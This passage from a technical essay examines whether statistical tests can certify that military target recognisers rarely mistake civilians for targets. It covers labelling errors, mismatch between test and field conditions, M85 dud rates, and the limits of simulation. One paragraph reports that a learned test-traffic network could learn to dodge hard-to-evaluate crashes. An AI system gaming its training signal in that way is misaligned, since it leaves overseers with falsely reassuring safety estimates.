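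Annotators also need a settled definition. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their category definitions repeatedly as annotators raised questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. States disagree about much harder questions, including how much doubt about a person's status should prevent an attack. Annotators far from a war zone could also easily misread what people there are wearing or carrying. Volkov's team were all European and had to look up unfamiliar objects such as the abaya, a loose robe that many Muslim women wear.

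### What a panel of reviewers can repair

Having several people review only the apparent errors takes much less work than checking every label several times. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review 676 apparent mistakes by an ImageNet classifier and found that 298 of them, or 44 per cent, were correct answers, unclear cases or faulty labels. Discussion helped because one panellist sometimes noticed evidence that the others had missed.

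This kind of review becomes more useful as recognisers improve, because faulty labels then account for a larger share of the apparent errors. Guo examined the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong and found that 61 per cent had faulty labels, compared with 11 per cent of all images.

However, reviewing only apparent errors can lower the error count but not raise it. If a civilian is wrongly labelled as military, a system that reports a target appears correct, so nobody reviews the report. Reviewers should therefore check every target report, including those that match their labels. They can do this only if the test includes the images labelled as military, which testers may have left out because only civilians count towards the 29,956 trials. Software that searches for wrong labels cannot fully replace this review, since the methods that Penquitt and colleagues tried missed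 up to 66 per cent of the label errors.

Adding reviewers makes labels much more accurate if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If each reviewer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. But if one vehicle in a thousand would fool every reviewer, the majority will be wrong at least that often, no matter how many people vote. Volkov and colleagues warn that majority voting reduces random errors but does not fix systematic bias. Northcutt and colleagues found that even a unanimous correction by five reviewers was occasionally wrong.

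Reviewers may also lean towards an answer suggested to them. Penquitt and colleagues found that on some image sets annotators chose a category more often after seeing it proposed, so a panel should vote before seeing the recogniser's answer.

Some cases will remain unclear. Leaving them out makes the test easier, since a recogniser is probably more likely to get them wrong. Guo instead counted all the unclear images as correctly labelled, then all of them as wrongly labelled, and got a range of only 60 to 63 per cent. The range can be much wider for rare errors. If 30 of a recogniser's target reports are unclear and it makes no other errors, its error count could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

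Testers can avoid most labelling problems by staging the scenes themselves, because they know what each truck is carrying and who is driving it. But a test range has a limited number of vehicles and one landscape, so the trials will be strongly correlated. Footage from real operations covers many more places and people, but someone has to establish who those people were, which is often difficult in war.

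## Whether the test resembles the field

Thirty thousand independent, correctly labelled trials can put an upper limit on the error rate only for the mix of conditions tested. In war, the weather, vehicles and behaviour may differ from those in the test, or difficult cases may be more common. The error rate can then be many times higher than the test indicated, even if the testers did everything else right.

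### The field rate as a weighted average

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of civilian objects that a recogniser meets in each set of conditions, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be its misidentification rates in those conditions. The shares add up to 1, and the rate over the whole field is

field rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A test result is the same kind of sum, but weighted by each category's share of the test cases. Two honest testers can therefore get different results from the same system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent.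 Either tester could calculate that figure by reweighting the results for cats and dogs to match Germany's ratio.

Reweighting works only for conditions that appear in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in a district are trucks with netting over their loads, and the recogniser mistakes 5 per cent of these for targets but makes no other errors. Its error rate in the field is 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, five times the required rate. If the test contains no netted trucks, the recogniser will pass however long the test is.

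A test with the same share of netted trucks as the field would almost certainly expose the problem. About 300 of the 29,956 vehicles would have netting, and they would produce about 15 errors on average. The chance of seeing no errors among them is about one in three million. A tester who already suspected netting would need only 59 netted trucks for a 95 per cent chance of at least one error. The tester in this example runs enough trials to find the problem but misses it because they never thought of netting.

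In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) gives a similar weighted calculation for self-driving cars and other systems, but concedes that nobody can determine the weights exactly for such complex systems. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation of the rate in use. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) expect the weights for military systems to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary".

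### How much of the field a test must cover

It is possible to calculate how much of the field a test can afford to leave out. Let u be the share of civilian objects that the recogniser meets outside the tested conditions, and q its error rate on them. If p is its error rate inside the tested conditions, then

field rate = (1 − u)p + uq

The test provides no information about q, so a cautious authority has to allow for the worst case, in which q is 1 and the recogniser mistakes every civilian it meets in untested conditions for a target. The field rate is then at least u, even if p is zero. It can meet a requirement of one in ten thousand only if fewer than one encounter in ten thousand happens in untested conditions.

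Showing that the tested conditions cover the field takes another zero-failure test. Someone has to draw 29,956 encounters at random from the field and find that every one falls within those conditions. Even this leaves no allowance for errors inside the conditions. To allow for both, the authority can split the one-in-ten-thousand error limit and the 5 per cent risk of a wrong certificate equally between the field sample and the trials. It then needs about 73,800 field encounters, all within the tested conditions, and another 73,800 error-free trials.

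Assuming that q is 1 is pessimistic. The table shows how much easier the task becomes if someone can justify a smaller upper limit on q, again assuming no errors inside the tested conditions.

| Highest plausible error rate in untested conditions | Largest share of encounters they can make up | Field samples needed, with none outside the tested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
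| 20% | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| 5% | 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 299 |

The difficulty is that someone has to justify the figure in the first column without having tested in those conditions.

Collecting field samples is easier than running trials in one respect, because the checker doesn't need to know whether a truck was civilian, only whether the test included that kind of truck, at that angle and in that weather. A reconnaissance aircraft could record most of these details. But the checker can compare only the factors on a list. If nobody listed netting, the checker won't notice if the test left out trucks under netting. The samples also have to come from the conflict in which the weapon will be used, and that conflict may not have started.

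A test can cover each factor well and still miss many encounters. Suppose it covers 99 per cent of encounters on each of ten unrelated factors, such as temperature, sun angle and road surface. About 9.6 per cent of encounters will fall outside the tested range on at least one factor. To bring that share below one in ten thousand, the test would have to miss no more than about one encounter in 100,000 on each factor.

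### Billions of combinations

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". It lists factors in weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions of combinations".

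Thirty yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is raining, give about a billion combinations, and forty give about a trillion. At a tenth of a second per image, testing each combination once would take more than three years for thirty factors and more than 3,000 years for forty.

A random sample of 29,956 encounters from the field would support the same bound however many combinations there were, just as a poll of a few thousand people can describe a country of millions. Sparrow and colleagues reject statistical sampling on the grounds that nobody knows the distribution to sample from. Testers who can't sample the field at random have to choose the combinations themselves, and then the number of combinations matters a great deal.

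The guidebook recommends fifteen methods for dealing with coverage, including statistically designed experiments, simulation, automated searches for outliers and boundary cases, mission-based tests, safeguards that operate while the system runs, and further testing after the military accepts it. The Department of Defense also warns that tests in ideal conditions can lead people to overestimate what a system can do. Its discussion of coverage gives no figure for how much is enough.

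Several of these methods are better at finding faults than at measuring how often they occur. With thirty yes-or-no factors, eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings, such as netting with a low sun. This is an efficient way to find faults, but eight tests cannot show that the fault rate is as low as one in ten thousand. Wiesbrock objects that this way of choosing combinations ignores how common each one is.

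Automated searches have the same limitation. If a search finds that trucks covered in netting fool the recogniser, engineers can retrain it or a commander can avoid using it near farms. If a search finds nothing, it gives no upper bound on the error rate unless someone knows how likely it was to find a fault. Sparrow and colleagues say efficient searching is essential but may not be sufficient.

### Recognisers in unfamiliar conditions

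One example gives some idea of how bad performance can get outside the tested conditions. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recogniser that had performed well in ideal conditions. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the recogniser first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

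The account leaves out how many images the Air Force used and what kinds of mistakes the recogniser made. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we cannot tell which mattered most. But the recogniser's high confidence is worrying, because raising the confidence threshold removes few errors if the scores stay high when the recogniser is wrong.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into a targeting platform. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

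A change of country had a similar effect. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that the models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson says in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the models began to find targets after the team gathered new satellite images and had them retrained overnight.

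These figures describe old versions of Maven, and recognisers have since improved. They also do not separate missed objects from false reports, so they do not show how often Maven mistook civilians for targets. A closer figure, from the same review, is the ten incorrect detections per square kilometre that Maven was still making long after its deployment in Ukraine. If each square kilometre contained 1,000 objects that Maven might misidentify, that would be one error in 100. The retraining shows that engineers can repair a weakness once they know about it, but in Ukraine they learned of it only after the war had started.

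Experiments on radar images are more informative, because the researcher can change one thing at a time. As described earlier, recognisers trained on the MSTAR collection partly learned the ground around the vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, from November 2026, repeats the test with a modern network. The network still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73.3 per cent of the time when the vehicle was blanked out and only a thin frame of background remained. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* points out that MSTAR tests normally hide this weakness, because the training and test images share backgrounds.

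*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) was meant to be more varied than earlier collections, most of which came from open places such as grassland. It includes urban and factory scenes and covers 40 models of civilian vehicle. In the 2026 experiments, researchers trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory, a town and woodland.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
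|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background improved accuracy in the new scenes by 8 percentage points, so the background had been misleading the network. But even with only the vehicle visible, the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Another network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, was right on only 16.8 per cent of whole images from the new scenes.

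Changing the viewing angle also lowered accuracy. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. In another experiment, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicles at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten vehicles as one of the other 30. A gap in the training data therefore tended to produce a wrong label, and this network could not output "unknown".

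All 40 vehicles were civilian, so none of these figures measures how often a system mistakes civilians for targets. Telling 40 models apart is also harder than telling trucks from tanks. Still, the results show that a 5 per cent error rate in an untested condition, as in the netting example, is not an extreme assumption.

Repeated testing in one place can also make a weapon less reliable elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) considers a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, they may unintentionally fit it to Europe and make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images.

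### Cluster munitions in trials and in war

The M85, a bomblet that artillery shells scatter over an area, is one of the few weapons with published failure rates from both tests and combat. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill civilians long after a war. In the negotiations that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, some states proposed exempting munitions with a dud rate below a fixed limit, such as 1 per cent. The M85 was the model for this proposal because it has a self-destruct mechanism in case it doesn't explode on landing.

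*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares the M85 submunition's results on test ranges with findings from southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006.

| Setting | Dud rate |
|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests in 2006, lower firing charge | 0.92% |
| Norwegian tests in 2006, higher firing charge | 1.47% |
| Norwegian tests in 2006, all bomblets | 1.11% |
| Three sites in Lebanon | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

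The British acceptance tests met a 1 per cent limit on duds, but when British stock was tested in Norway in 2005, the dud rate was 2.3 per cent. Norway's 2006 tests narrowly exceeded the limit, with 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets. Two-thirds of those bomblets came from shells fired with the lower charge, and if all of them had, Norway's stock would have passed.

The gap between the Norwegian tests and Lebanon is too large to be chance. The 104 duds in the tests put the 95 per cent upper bound on the dud rate at about 1.3 per cent. Bomblets from the same shell may fail together, but even if each of the 192 shells counts as a single trial, the bound is only between 3 and 4 per cent. At Lebanon's rate of roughly 10 per cent, the tests would have produced about 940 duds.

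However, conditions in the Norwegian tests differed from those in Lebanon. The Norwegian range was a gently sloping field of sand and gravel. Nearly all the bomblets that armed exploded when they hit this hard ground, so the trials barely tested the self-destruct mechanism, which prevented only 26 duds. In Lebanon, many bomblets fell among olive trees or onto loose soil. The Israeli bomblets were also six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, and Israel's longer gun barrels allowed a stronger charge, which spins the bomblets faster and makes more of them fail.

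The combat figures are less exact than the test figures. The investigators had to work out from the fragments how many shells had landed at each site, and only three sites had enough evidence for a firm estimate. Those sites may not be typical. But the investigators also left out cases in which a whole shell failed to open properly, which lowered their estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports a similar gap between the dud rates of 2 to 5 per cent that some manufacturers claim and the 10 to 30 per cent that clearance specialists have frequently reported.

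Officials nevertheless quoted test results as if they applied wherever the weapon was used. In June 2003 a British defence minister told Parliament that acceptance tests for a bomblet shell had "confirmed a maximum failure rate of 2 per cent" (Hansard, 2003). Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears unexploded bomblets and opposes their use, reissued the M85 study in 2025. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), the organisation rejects claims that any manufacturer can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat.

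The Norwegian trials were large and carefully monitored, yet they found a dud rate about one-ninth of that in Lebanon. A dud is a mechanical failure, so there is no reason to expect a recogniser's error rate to rise by the same factor in the field.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The olive trees in the M85's case were not planted to defeat it, but a recogniser faces an enemy who can choose where to fight, when to move and how to disguise vehicles. These choices change the weight each condition carries in the field rate.

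Suppose again that a recogniser misidentifies 5 per cent of netted civilian trucks and no other vehicles, but that only one civilian vehicle in 1,000 is a netted truck. The recogniser then misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 20,000, which is half the maximum allowed rate. Later the enemy moves its rocket launchers into farmland, and the recogniser is used there, where one civilian vehicle in 100 is a netted truck. The error rate rises to one in 2,000, five times the maximum, even though the software is the same and the original test was representative when the testers ran it.

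The error rate in the field isn't fixed, because it depends on how the enemy acts. The only upper limit that holds however the enemy acts is the rate in the worst condition, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition and can't exceed the highest of them. To show that the worst condition meets the requirement, testers would need to run a separate zero-failure test for every condition and know that their list of conditions was complete.

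Most enemies want a recogniser to miss their weapons. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. These misses do not in themselves endanger civilians, but attempts to reduce them can. A commander may lower the detection threshold to find the hidden vehicles, which also increases misidentifications. Engineers may instead retrain the recogniser on disguised launchers, which look more like ordinary trucks, and it may then mistake more trucks for launchers. An enemy that benefits when its opponent kills civilians might also try to cause such errors deliberately.

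Testers can imitate an enemy, but their imitation may be out of date. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that American laboratories and ranges do not sufficiently represent current or future threats. It adds that adversaries are developing threats faster than the Pentagon can build detailed models of them.

Enemies deceive soldiers too, so human error rates can change just as a recogniser's can. Deception therefore doesn't prove that people are safer. But a certificate would be based on a misidentification rate measured before the war, and deception can still make that rate wrong.

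### Limits on place, time and target type

Supporters of such weapons can reply that nobody needs to certify a recogniser for every possible war. An authority could approve it only for, say, warships in a marked area of sea, for six hours, in clear weather. Burton's calculation allows for this because it counts only inputs that satisfy stated assumptions. If the weapon never operates where those assumptions are false, only the error rate within the limits matters.

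Software can enforce some limits, since a weapon can usually measure its position, the time and the angle of its sensor. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* suggests, for example, that the system refer an image to an analyst if its viewing angle is too far from that of the nearest example in the library. Narrow limits also make field samples easier to collect. A state could fly an unarmed sensor over the same stretch of sea for months and record 30,000 encounters, although shipping may change once a war begins.

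Manson describes hearing an argument of this type about a war in the Pacific. Commanders might declare a section of sea to be enemy waters after giving civilian ships time to leave. They might then accept algorithms that can detect something there, even if the algorithms cannot identify the ship.

This would protect civilians mainly by getting them out of the area. If the weapon treats everything there as hostile, it misidentifies 100 per cent of civilian boats, and the number it attacks depends on how many stayed. Testing the recogniser then adds little to evidence about how many boats remain. Clearing the area and distinguishing civilian boats from targets work better together. If 20 civilian boats remain, a recogniser with an error rate of one in ten thousand has about a 0.2 per cent chance of misidentifying any of them. At a 5 per cent error rate, it would misidentify one on average.

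The limits also have to hold almost without exception, because even rare breaches can push the field error rate above what the authority allows. Suppose jamming or a navigation fault puts one encounter in 1,000 outside the approved area, and the recogniser misidentifies 20 per cent of the civilians there. Those breaches alone add 2 in 10,000 to the field rate, twice the total the authority allows.

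People may also loosen the limits. The Department of Defense observes that forces often find new uses for their weapons. It cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which operators learned to use against moving vehicles. The department expects autonomous systems to need similar adaptations. The Pentagon has also relaxed a numerical limit on cluster munitions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2008 policy required that those used after 2018 leave less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers, but a 2017 policy let commanders use less reliable ones in extreme situations.

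The reply is strongest for weapons that attack radars or warships in places with few civilians, where the authority can describe the conditions in advance and a software lock can enforce them. It is much weaker for weapons that attack trucks or people in a town. Limits on where and when the weapon may operate cannot control what civilians there wear, carry or put over their loads, and the enemy can still choose which streets to fight in.

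## Whether simulation can supply the missing trials

A simulator can put a truck covered in netting on a wet road at dusk as often as a tester wants, and simulated trials, like staged scenes, come with correct labels. But they can replace real trials only if a computer can run enough of them and the results hold for real vehicles and sensors. Engineers have made good progress on running enough trials, but more computing cannot remove the limit on how well the results carry over.

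### Counting errors in random runs

The simplest method is to draw encounters at random, in the proportions expected in the field, and count the errors. If a recogniser misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 10,000, a million simulated civilian vehicles will produce about 100 errors, and the estimated rate will typically be within about 10 per cent of the true rate. A 95 per cent interval of ±10 per cent requires about 3.8 million simulated vehicles.

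A computer can classify a million images in little more than a day, although generating realistic ones may take much longer. The method requires many more runs when errors are rarer or when an authority wants a separate rate for each set of conditions. Estimating a rate of one in ten million with the same precision takes a billion runs.

### Testing mostly where errors are likely

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it simulates error-prone encounters far more often than they occur in the field, then corrects for having done so. The tester first guesses which encounters cause errors and draws runs from a mix that contains many more of them. Each error then counts as a weight instead of as one. If P(x) is the chance of encounter x in the field and q(x) is its chance in the test, the weight is P(x) ÷ q(x), and after n runs

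estimated rate = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of all runs that ended in an error)

Suppose one civilian vehicle in 500 is a netted truck, and the recogniser misidentifies 5 per cent of these trucks and no other vehicles. Its error rate is 0.002 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. A tester who suspects that netting causes errors makes half of the simulated vehicles netted trucks, and so gives each error on a netted truck a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.5, or 0.004. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 vehicles are netted trucks and the recogniser misidentifies about 250 of them. The weights of these errors add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate. Estimating the rate to within 10 per cent takes about 3,900 runs with this method, compared with about a million if netted trucks are simulated at their real frequency.

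The saving depends on guessing well where the errors are. The estimate is right on average only if every encounter that could cause an error has some chance of appearing in the test. Even then, a short test can badly underestimate the rate. Suppose the recogniser also misidentifies one ordinary vehicle in 10,000, which doubles its true error rate to about 2 in 10,000. A test of 3,900 runs includes about 1,950 ordinary vehicles, and there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them causes an error. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, with no sign of the problem in the results. If one ordinary vehicle did cause an error, its weight of about 2 would add 5 in 10,000 to the estimate.

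*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also notes that importance sampling gives unbiased estimates, but that with few simulations it is hard to say how much confidence they deserve. Errors are a real possibility in ordinary conditions too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90 per cent of self-driving car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

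Setting the weights also requires knowing how common each encounter is in the field. If netted trucks are really one vehicle in 100, the true error rate is five times the estimate, and more simulation runs will not correct it.

### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can search for errors when the tester doesn't know where they are. The tester defines a number that measures how close the system is to failing, such as the distance by which two aircraft miss each other. The program repeatedly changes the simulated conditions, using that number to move closer to failure. For a recogniser, the number could be the gap between a civilian truck's score and the threshold for reporting a target. The program might lower the sun, turn the truck and add netting until the score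 crosses the threshold.

Corso and colleagues distinguish finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They consider the last of these the important one for certification. A search that finds 500 failures in 10,000 runs does not show a failure rate of 5 per cent, because most of its runs were near failures it had already found. Finding the most likely failure does not give the rate either. If the likeliest error occurs once in a million encounters, a thousand different errors, each half as likely, would together occur at five times the required rate.

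A search can still make importance sampling more efficient by identifying which encounters to simulate more often. But the search may stop at the first group of failures it finds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that common search methods usually find only some of the ways a system can fail.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with a learned search in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver near the car under test should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Almost every moment in traffic is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from, so they trained it only on the critical moments and skipped more than 99 per cent of the time steps.

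On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating a car's crash rate to within 30 per cent would have taken 190 million 400-metre tests in ordinary traffic. When a trained network made the traffic more dangerous, it took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about three tests per thousand in the dangerous traffic and about 1.6 per ten million in ordinary traffic. After weighting to correct for the added danger, the two estimates agreed to within the precision of the experiment.

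An alternative way of training the network gave crash rates that were too low. The network learned only from situations that its own current choices produced, so if it missed a manoeuvre that caused crashes, the training data would never include that manoeuvre to correct the error. Worse, the training rewarded precise estimates, so the network could learn to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues prevented this by using a fixed rule to collect the training data. They could check the result against 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, but a tester who uses the method to avoid running that many tests could not make the same check.

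They also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by simulated vehicles. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in ordinary traffic. The simulator sent the simulated vehicles' positions to the car by radio, so the car did not have to recognise them.

Later work from this line of research also does not test recognition. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated tests of the open-source driving system Autoware, which crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The simulator gave Autoware's planning software the correct positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. Liu and colleagues say they test how a car behaves when its system is fully functional and free of errors.

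This is a reasonable way to test a car's decisions, but a target recogniser makes no decisions of that kind. Testing one in simulation means giving it simulated sensor data, so the result depends on how closely those data resemble what a real sensor would record.

### How many real trials a simulator needs

Imagine that a tester could recreate every field encounter in the simulator, with the same vehicle, angle and light. Whenever the recogniser makes an error in the field, it either makes one in the simulated copy too or gets the copy right. The field rate is the sum of these two cases. The first cannot be more common than simulated errors as a whole, so

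field rate ≤ simulated rate + rate of field errors that the simulation does not show

With enough simulated runs, testers can estimate the simulated rate as precisely as they want, but no number of runs can measure the last term, which is the part of the simulation gap that endangers civilians. Measuring it requires paired trials, in which the recogniser classifies a real vehicle whose status the tester knows, and then its simulated copy.

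Each paired trial either shows a field error that the simulation missed or does not, so the zero-failure formula applies again. To show that such errors occur at most once in 10,000 encounters, a tester needs 29,956 paired trials without one. With 1,000 such trials, the tester can show only that the rate is at most about 0.3 per cent, thirty times the required limit, even if a trillion simulated runs have produced no errors.

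A test without a simulator needs the same number of real trials. If the recogniser makes no errors in them, they already support the required rate without the simulation. Pairing helps when a real trial produces an error and the simulated copy produces it too. That error does not count as a disagreement, and the tester can use cheap simulated runs to estimate how common such errors are. But those errors still count towards the simulated error rate, so the tester must show a lower disagreement rate, which takes more than 29,956 paired trials.

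Testers could avoid paired trials by proving that the simulator is close to reality in every respect. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which is about control software trained in simulation, measures the gap by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. Part of the gap is in the starting conditions, and the rest is in how events unfold from there.

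If the distance between simulated and real images is below one in 10,000, a recogniser's error rates on the two must differ by less than that. This standard is so strict that, given an equal mix of real and simulated images, no observer could sort more than 50.005 per cent of them correctly on average. If anyone can sort 60 per cent correctly, the distance is at least 0.2, which is 2,000 times the limit. Whatever gives the simulated images away may not affect the recogniser, but the tester can establish that only by comparing its outputs on real and simulated vehicles. The method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* also relies on real trials, and its analysis counts how many each test uses up.

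### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A simulator that makes mistakes can still reduce the number of real trials needed if its mistakes are predictable. Suppose a recogniser misidentifies 3 per cent of vehicles in a large simulated test. In a set of paired trials, run both in the field and in simulation, its real error rate is 1 percentage point higher than its simulated rate. The best estimate for the field is then 4 per cent. In this method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, the paired trials correct the bias in the simulated estimate.

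The older method of control variates is similar but also adjusts how much weight the simulation gets. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to estimate average performance from n paired trials and k additional simulated ones. With the best weighting, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)) × (variance of a single real result)

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same encounter. With very many simulated trials, k ÷ (k + n) is close to 1, and the variance is multiplied by about 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.19, so about a fifth as many real trials give the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the real trials. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that the fraction of real trials saved is about R², the share of the variation in real results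 that the predictions explain.

In their best example, Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came to other vehicles, on average, as it drove through intersections. Their simulator reconstructed real drives from recorded sensor data. The simulated and real distances were almost perfectly correlated, so 138 real drives paired with their simulations were as informative as 807 real drives alone. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by much less.

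| Quantity measured | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Car's distance from other vehicles at intersections | 0.995 | 83% |
| Robot arm, first control program | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, second program, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Four-legged robot's error in following a speed command | 0.07 | almost none |
| Robot arm, second program, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

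The last row is the most worrying for target recognition. The robot succeeded more often once Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position. The simulator had correctly shown that position to be difficult, but it could not predict the few failures at the easier ones. A recogniser good enough to be considered for certification fails far less often than this robot.

Extra simulation did not make up for the shortage of real trials in a study by Badithela and colleagues. They added up to 50,000 simulated trials to 60 paired real and simulated ones, and the confidence interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the differences between the real and simulated results.

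### Correlation when errors are rare

When errors are as rare as one in 10,000 and the recogniser errs about equally often in simulation and in the field, the correlation between simulated and field errors is roughly the share of field errors that the recogniser repeats on simulated copies of the same vehicles. A correlation of 0.9 therefore means that it repeats about nine in ten of its field errors in simulation.

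Overall agreement between simulator and field is almost no guide to the share of field errors that the simulator predicts. A simulator in which the recogniser never makes a mistake would agree with the field on 99.99 per cent of vehicles but predict none of the field errors.

A tester needs real errors to measure what share of them the simulation reproduces. If the paired trials contain no errors, the tester cannot calculate a correlation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the simulation reproduces at least nine in ten errors takes 29 field errors, all of them reproduced. If the system makes one error per 10,000 vehicles, collecting 29 takes about 290,000 real trials, nearly ten times as many as the zero-failure test.

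Even if the tester were given a simulator whose results had a correlation of 0.9 with those of real trials, the saving would be modest. Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 to within 20 per cent would take about 182,000 real trials instead of about 960,000.

The formulas also become less reliable when events are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* relies mainly on large-sample approximations and assumes independent data. If only three of thirty thousand trials contain errors, the estimate depends on those three, so the approximations may be poor even with that many trials. Frames from the same flight also violate the independence assumption.

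A recogniser gives a score as well as an answer. Scores vary on every image, so a few hundred paired trials could show whether simulated and real scores correlate. This is a good way to improve a simulator, but misidentifications come from the few civilian vehicles with extreme scores. A simulator can predict scores well for ordinary trucks while missing the glint that makes one truck look like a launcher. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may not fully capture safety-critical concerns, and they leave its extension to extreme outcomes for future work.

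### Synthetic radar images

In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs real radar images of ten military vehicles from the MSTAR collection with synthetic images computed from three-dimensional models of the same vehicles. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained recognisers only on the synthetic images and tested them on the real ones. They found that differences between the synthetic and real images made it hard for the recognisers to learn features that worked on both. After changing the training methods and combining several networks, they reached just over 95 per cent accuracy.

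That is a good result for software that had never seen a real radar image, but the remaining errors are hundreds of times more common than the required rate. The result also measures whether synthetic images are good enough for training. To find out whether they are good enough for testing, someone would have to give a finished recogniser both images in each pair and count how often it got the synthetic one right and the real one wrong.

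The public version of SAMPLE has a little over 1,300 pairs of real and synthetic images. Even if a recogniser gave the same answer for both images in every pair, the upper bound on its rate of disagreement would be about 1 in 450. All ten vehicles are military, so the dataset cannot show whether synthetic civilian trucks cause the same misidentifications as real ones.

### The F-35 simulator

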